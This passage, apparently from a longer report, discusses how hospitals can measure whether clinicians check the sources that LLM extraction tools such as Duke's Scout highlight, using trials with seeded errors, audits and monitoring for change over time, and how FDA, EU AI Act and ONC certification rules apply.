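The number of values reviewers must read to encounter 291 wrong ones depends on the error rate. The times below assume 30 seconds per value.

| Share of values that are wrong | Values to review per group | Review time per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, with seeded errors | 1,455 | 12.1 hours |
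| 5% | 5,820 | 48.5 hours |
| 1% | 29,100 | 242.5 hours |

The formula treats every decision as independent, but one reviewer's decisions are correlated because some reviewers are more careful than others. If each reviewer sees *m* wrong values and the correlation is ρ, the required number of wrong values is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 15 wrong values per reviewer and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.7, so each group would need about 495 wrong values, or 33 reviewers. The trial would need fewer reviewers if each of them used both displays, because it could then compare each reviewer's results on one display with their results on the other.

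These figures cover only one kind of error. The trial would need that many errors of each kind to test separately whether highlights help when the highlighted text contradicts the wrong value and when it seems to support it. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 30% to 25%, would require about 1,247 wrong values per group before the adjustment for reviewers.

Seeding errors makes the trial practical, but frequent errors will probably also keep reviewers more alert than they would be in daily use. The researchers could give some reviewers a long series with few errors to see whether their attention fades. That comparison would still be imprecise, so researchers can answer some questions only once the tool is in daily use.

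### How often clinicians open the sources

The simplest measure after launch is the share of accepted values whose source the reviewer opened. No hospital appears to have published this figure for a clinical AI tool.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Duke, reports that 2,635 people completed 80,465 tasks with Scout between September 2025 and early August 2026. Duke logs the response, citations, cost, response time and feedback for every reusable task. The paper's main results cover who used Scout and for what, but not how often people opened an evidence card.

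Surveys give a rough idea of how much clinicians think they check. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked 56 regular users of AI at a Romanian hospital to estimate how much of its output they verified line by line before putting it in the record. The average estimate was 70.3%, and people who trusted AI more reported checking less. Nearly two thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Most used ChatGPT, not a tool connected to patient records, and people may overstate how carefully they check. When Ding and colleagues recorded online participants' mouse movements, they found that participants looked at citations for fewer than one answer in ten.

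A hospital should break the opening rate down by field and by user. The busiest fifth of Scout's users, by tasks per active day, accounted for 59% of all tasks, so one overall rate would mostly reflect their behavior. If the software opens every source automatically, the rate means little, and the time a reviewer spends with the source on screen would be more informative, though it wouldn't prove that they read it.

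It isn't necessarily bad if users open the highlighted source less often over time, since experienced users may learn which values need checking. To tell whether they have, the hospital also needs to know how many incorrect values they accept.

### Hidden errors and audits

Hospitals could measure how often reviewers accept wrong values by hiding a few known errors among the values for review. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers accepted 40 of 200 hidden errors, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 26%. If reviewers opened sources less often over six months but this rate stayed the same, they would probably be choosing well which sources to open. If they opened sources less often and accepted more errors, the hospital might require them to open the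 source for high-risk fields.

Planting errors would be too dangerous on a screen that doctors use to treat patients, because a false dose could reach someone before the software removed it. The method is better suited to registry and research work, provided that staff know in advance that tests will occur and the true values are stored separately. Even there, it tests only how people handle the kinds of errors that the testers anticipated.

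Audits can find other errors by checking a blind sample drawn only from the values that reviewers accepted. If 300 accepted values contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A sample of 30 without errors would only suggest a rate below about 10%. Duke requires at least 30 evaluated runs before a saved Scout task can move beyond limited use, which is reasonable for finding common faults but too few for rare ones. By August 2026, two of 752 saved tasks had completed approval for use across the health system.

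Expert review can find serious faults even in small samples. Clinicians who tested a discharge-summary task in April 2026 noticed that Scout sometimes misread dose instructions and added up the doses incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only people who knew how clinicians write such instructions could spot the mistake. The faulty output never entered a patient's chart. Duke changed the task so that it copied medication information word for word and did no dose calculations, then applied the rule to all of Scout. Copied instructions are also easier to check against a highlight than calculated totals are.

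### Changes over the months

Test results from before launch may no longer apply when the model, the documents or the users change. Shah and colleagues describe how Stanford handles this for its *automations*, which perform a fixed task for many patients. Staff rerun a set of cases with known answers whenever a model changes. They also periodically re-extract some of the same patients' data, which can reveal a fault in retrieving documents even if the model hasn't changed. For each automation, they may also track how often people open, view or copy its output.

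A change made to save money can also affect accuracy. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire history with a two-year window, although users could still enter earlier dates by hand. The median cost was $1.51 for a whole-history task and $0.13 for a 30-day one. For the invented patient, a two-year search in October 2026 would miss the March 2024 echocardiogram report. Scout would still find the current ejection fraction of 50%, but it might miss the dated 35% that shows his heart has improved. A test set should therefore include older facts, and the log should record which dates each search covered.

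### Where the rules apply

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption:

- The software does not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing.
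- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition is relevant to source highlighting only when the extraction software makes a recommendation. Software that just copies an ejection fraction into a registry makes no recommendation, and it probably isn't a medical device anyway. If the software uses the value to recommend a defibrillator, a highlight can show the clinician which measurement the recommendation is based on. But the condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a display could meet it even if clinicians rarely opened the sources.

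A highlight alone would probably not meet the FDA's recommendations. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency also recommends stating the intended use, the patient group and the required data, and describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Considering urgency makes sense because a doctor with only seconds to decide has little chance to review anything.

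Adding a highlight does not exempt software from FDA device requirements if the software measures the ejection fraction from the ultrasound images themselves. According to its own examples, the FDA does not plan to enforce those requirements on software that drafts a report summary and a recommended diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, but it does regulate software that produces the findings from the image.

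In the European Union, Article 14 of the Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article, these people must be able to interpret and override the output, and should be aware of automation bias. It doesn't require source highlights or set a limit on accepted errors. In healthcare, the high-risk category mainly covers medical devices that need outside assessment and certain listed uses, such as triage of emergency patients. An extraction tool that only fills a research database would probably fall outside it. The Act also doesn't govern a doctor's use of a consumer chatbot to process a clinic letter. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that data-protection law, professional standards and hospital policy apply instead.

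The United States is also loosening its certification rules for electronic record systems. In December 2025, ONC, the federal office in charge, proposed dropping 34 of 60 certification criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation* (2026) lists "safety-enhanced design", which covers usability testing, among the 34. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that developers will still have to attest to safety-enhanced design but will no longer have to meet its requirements for final user testing and reporting. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026.

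The final rule also removes the duty to provide "source attributes" for AI tools. These are information about the AI model itself, not passages from a patient's record. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that ONC calls them a "model card". Hospitals and physicians' groups wanted to keep the cards, but regulators said few clinicians used them (HealthDay, 2026). Their removal does not affect source highlighting, but it leaves reviewers with less information about how a tool was tested.

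These certification rules apply to developers of certified record systems and the AI tools supplied with them. They would not normally cover a separate extraction product or one that a hospital builds, as Duke did. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that contracts will replace some of the requirements that the rule removes. A hospital buying an extraction tool could ask in its contract for logs of opened sources, notice of model changes, and results from a test with seeded errors.
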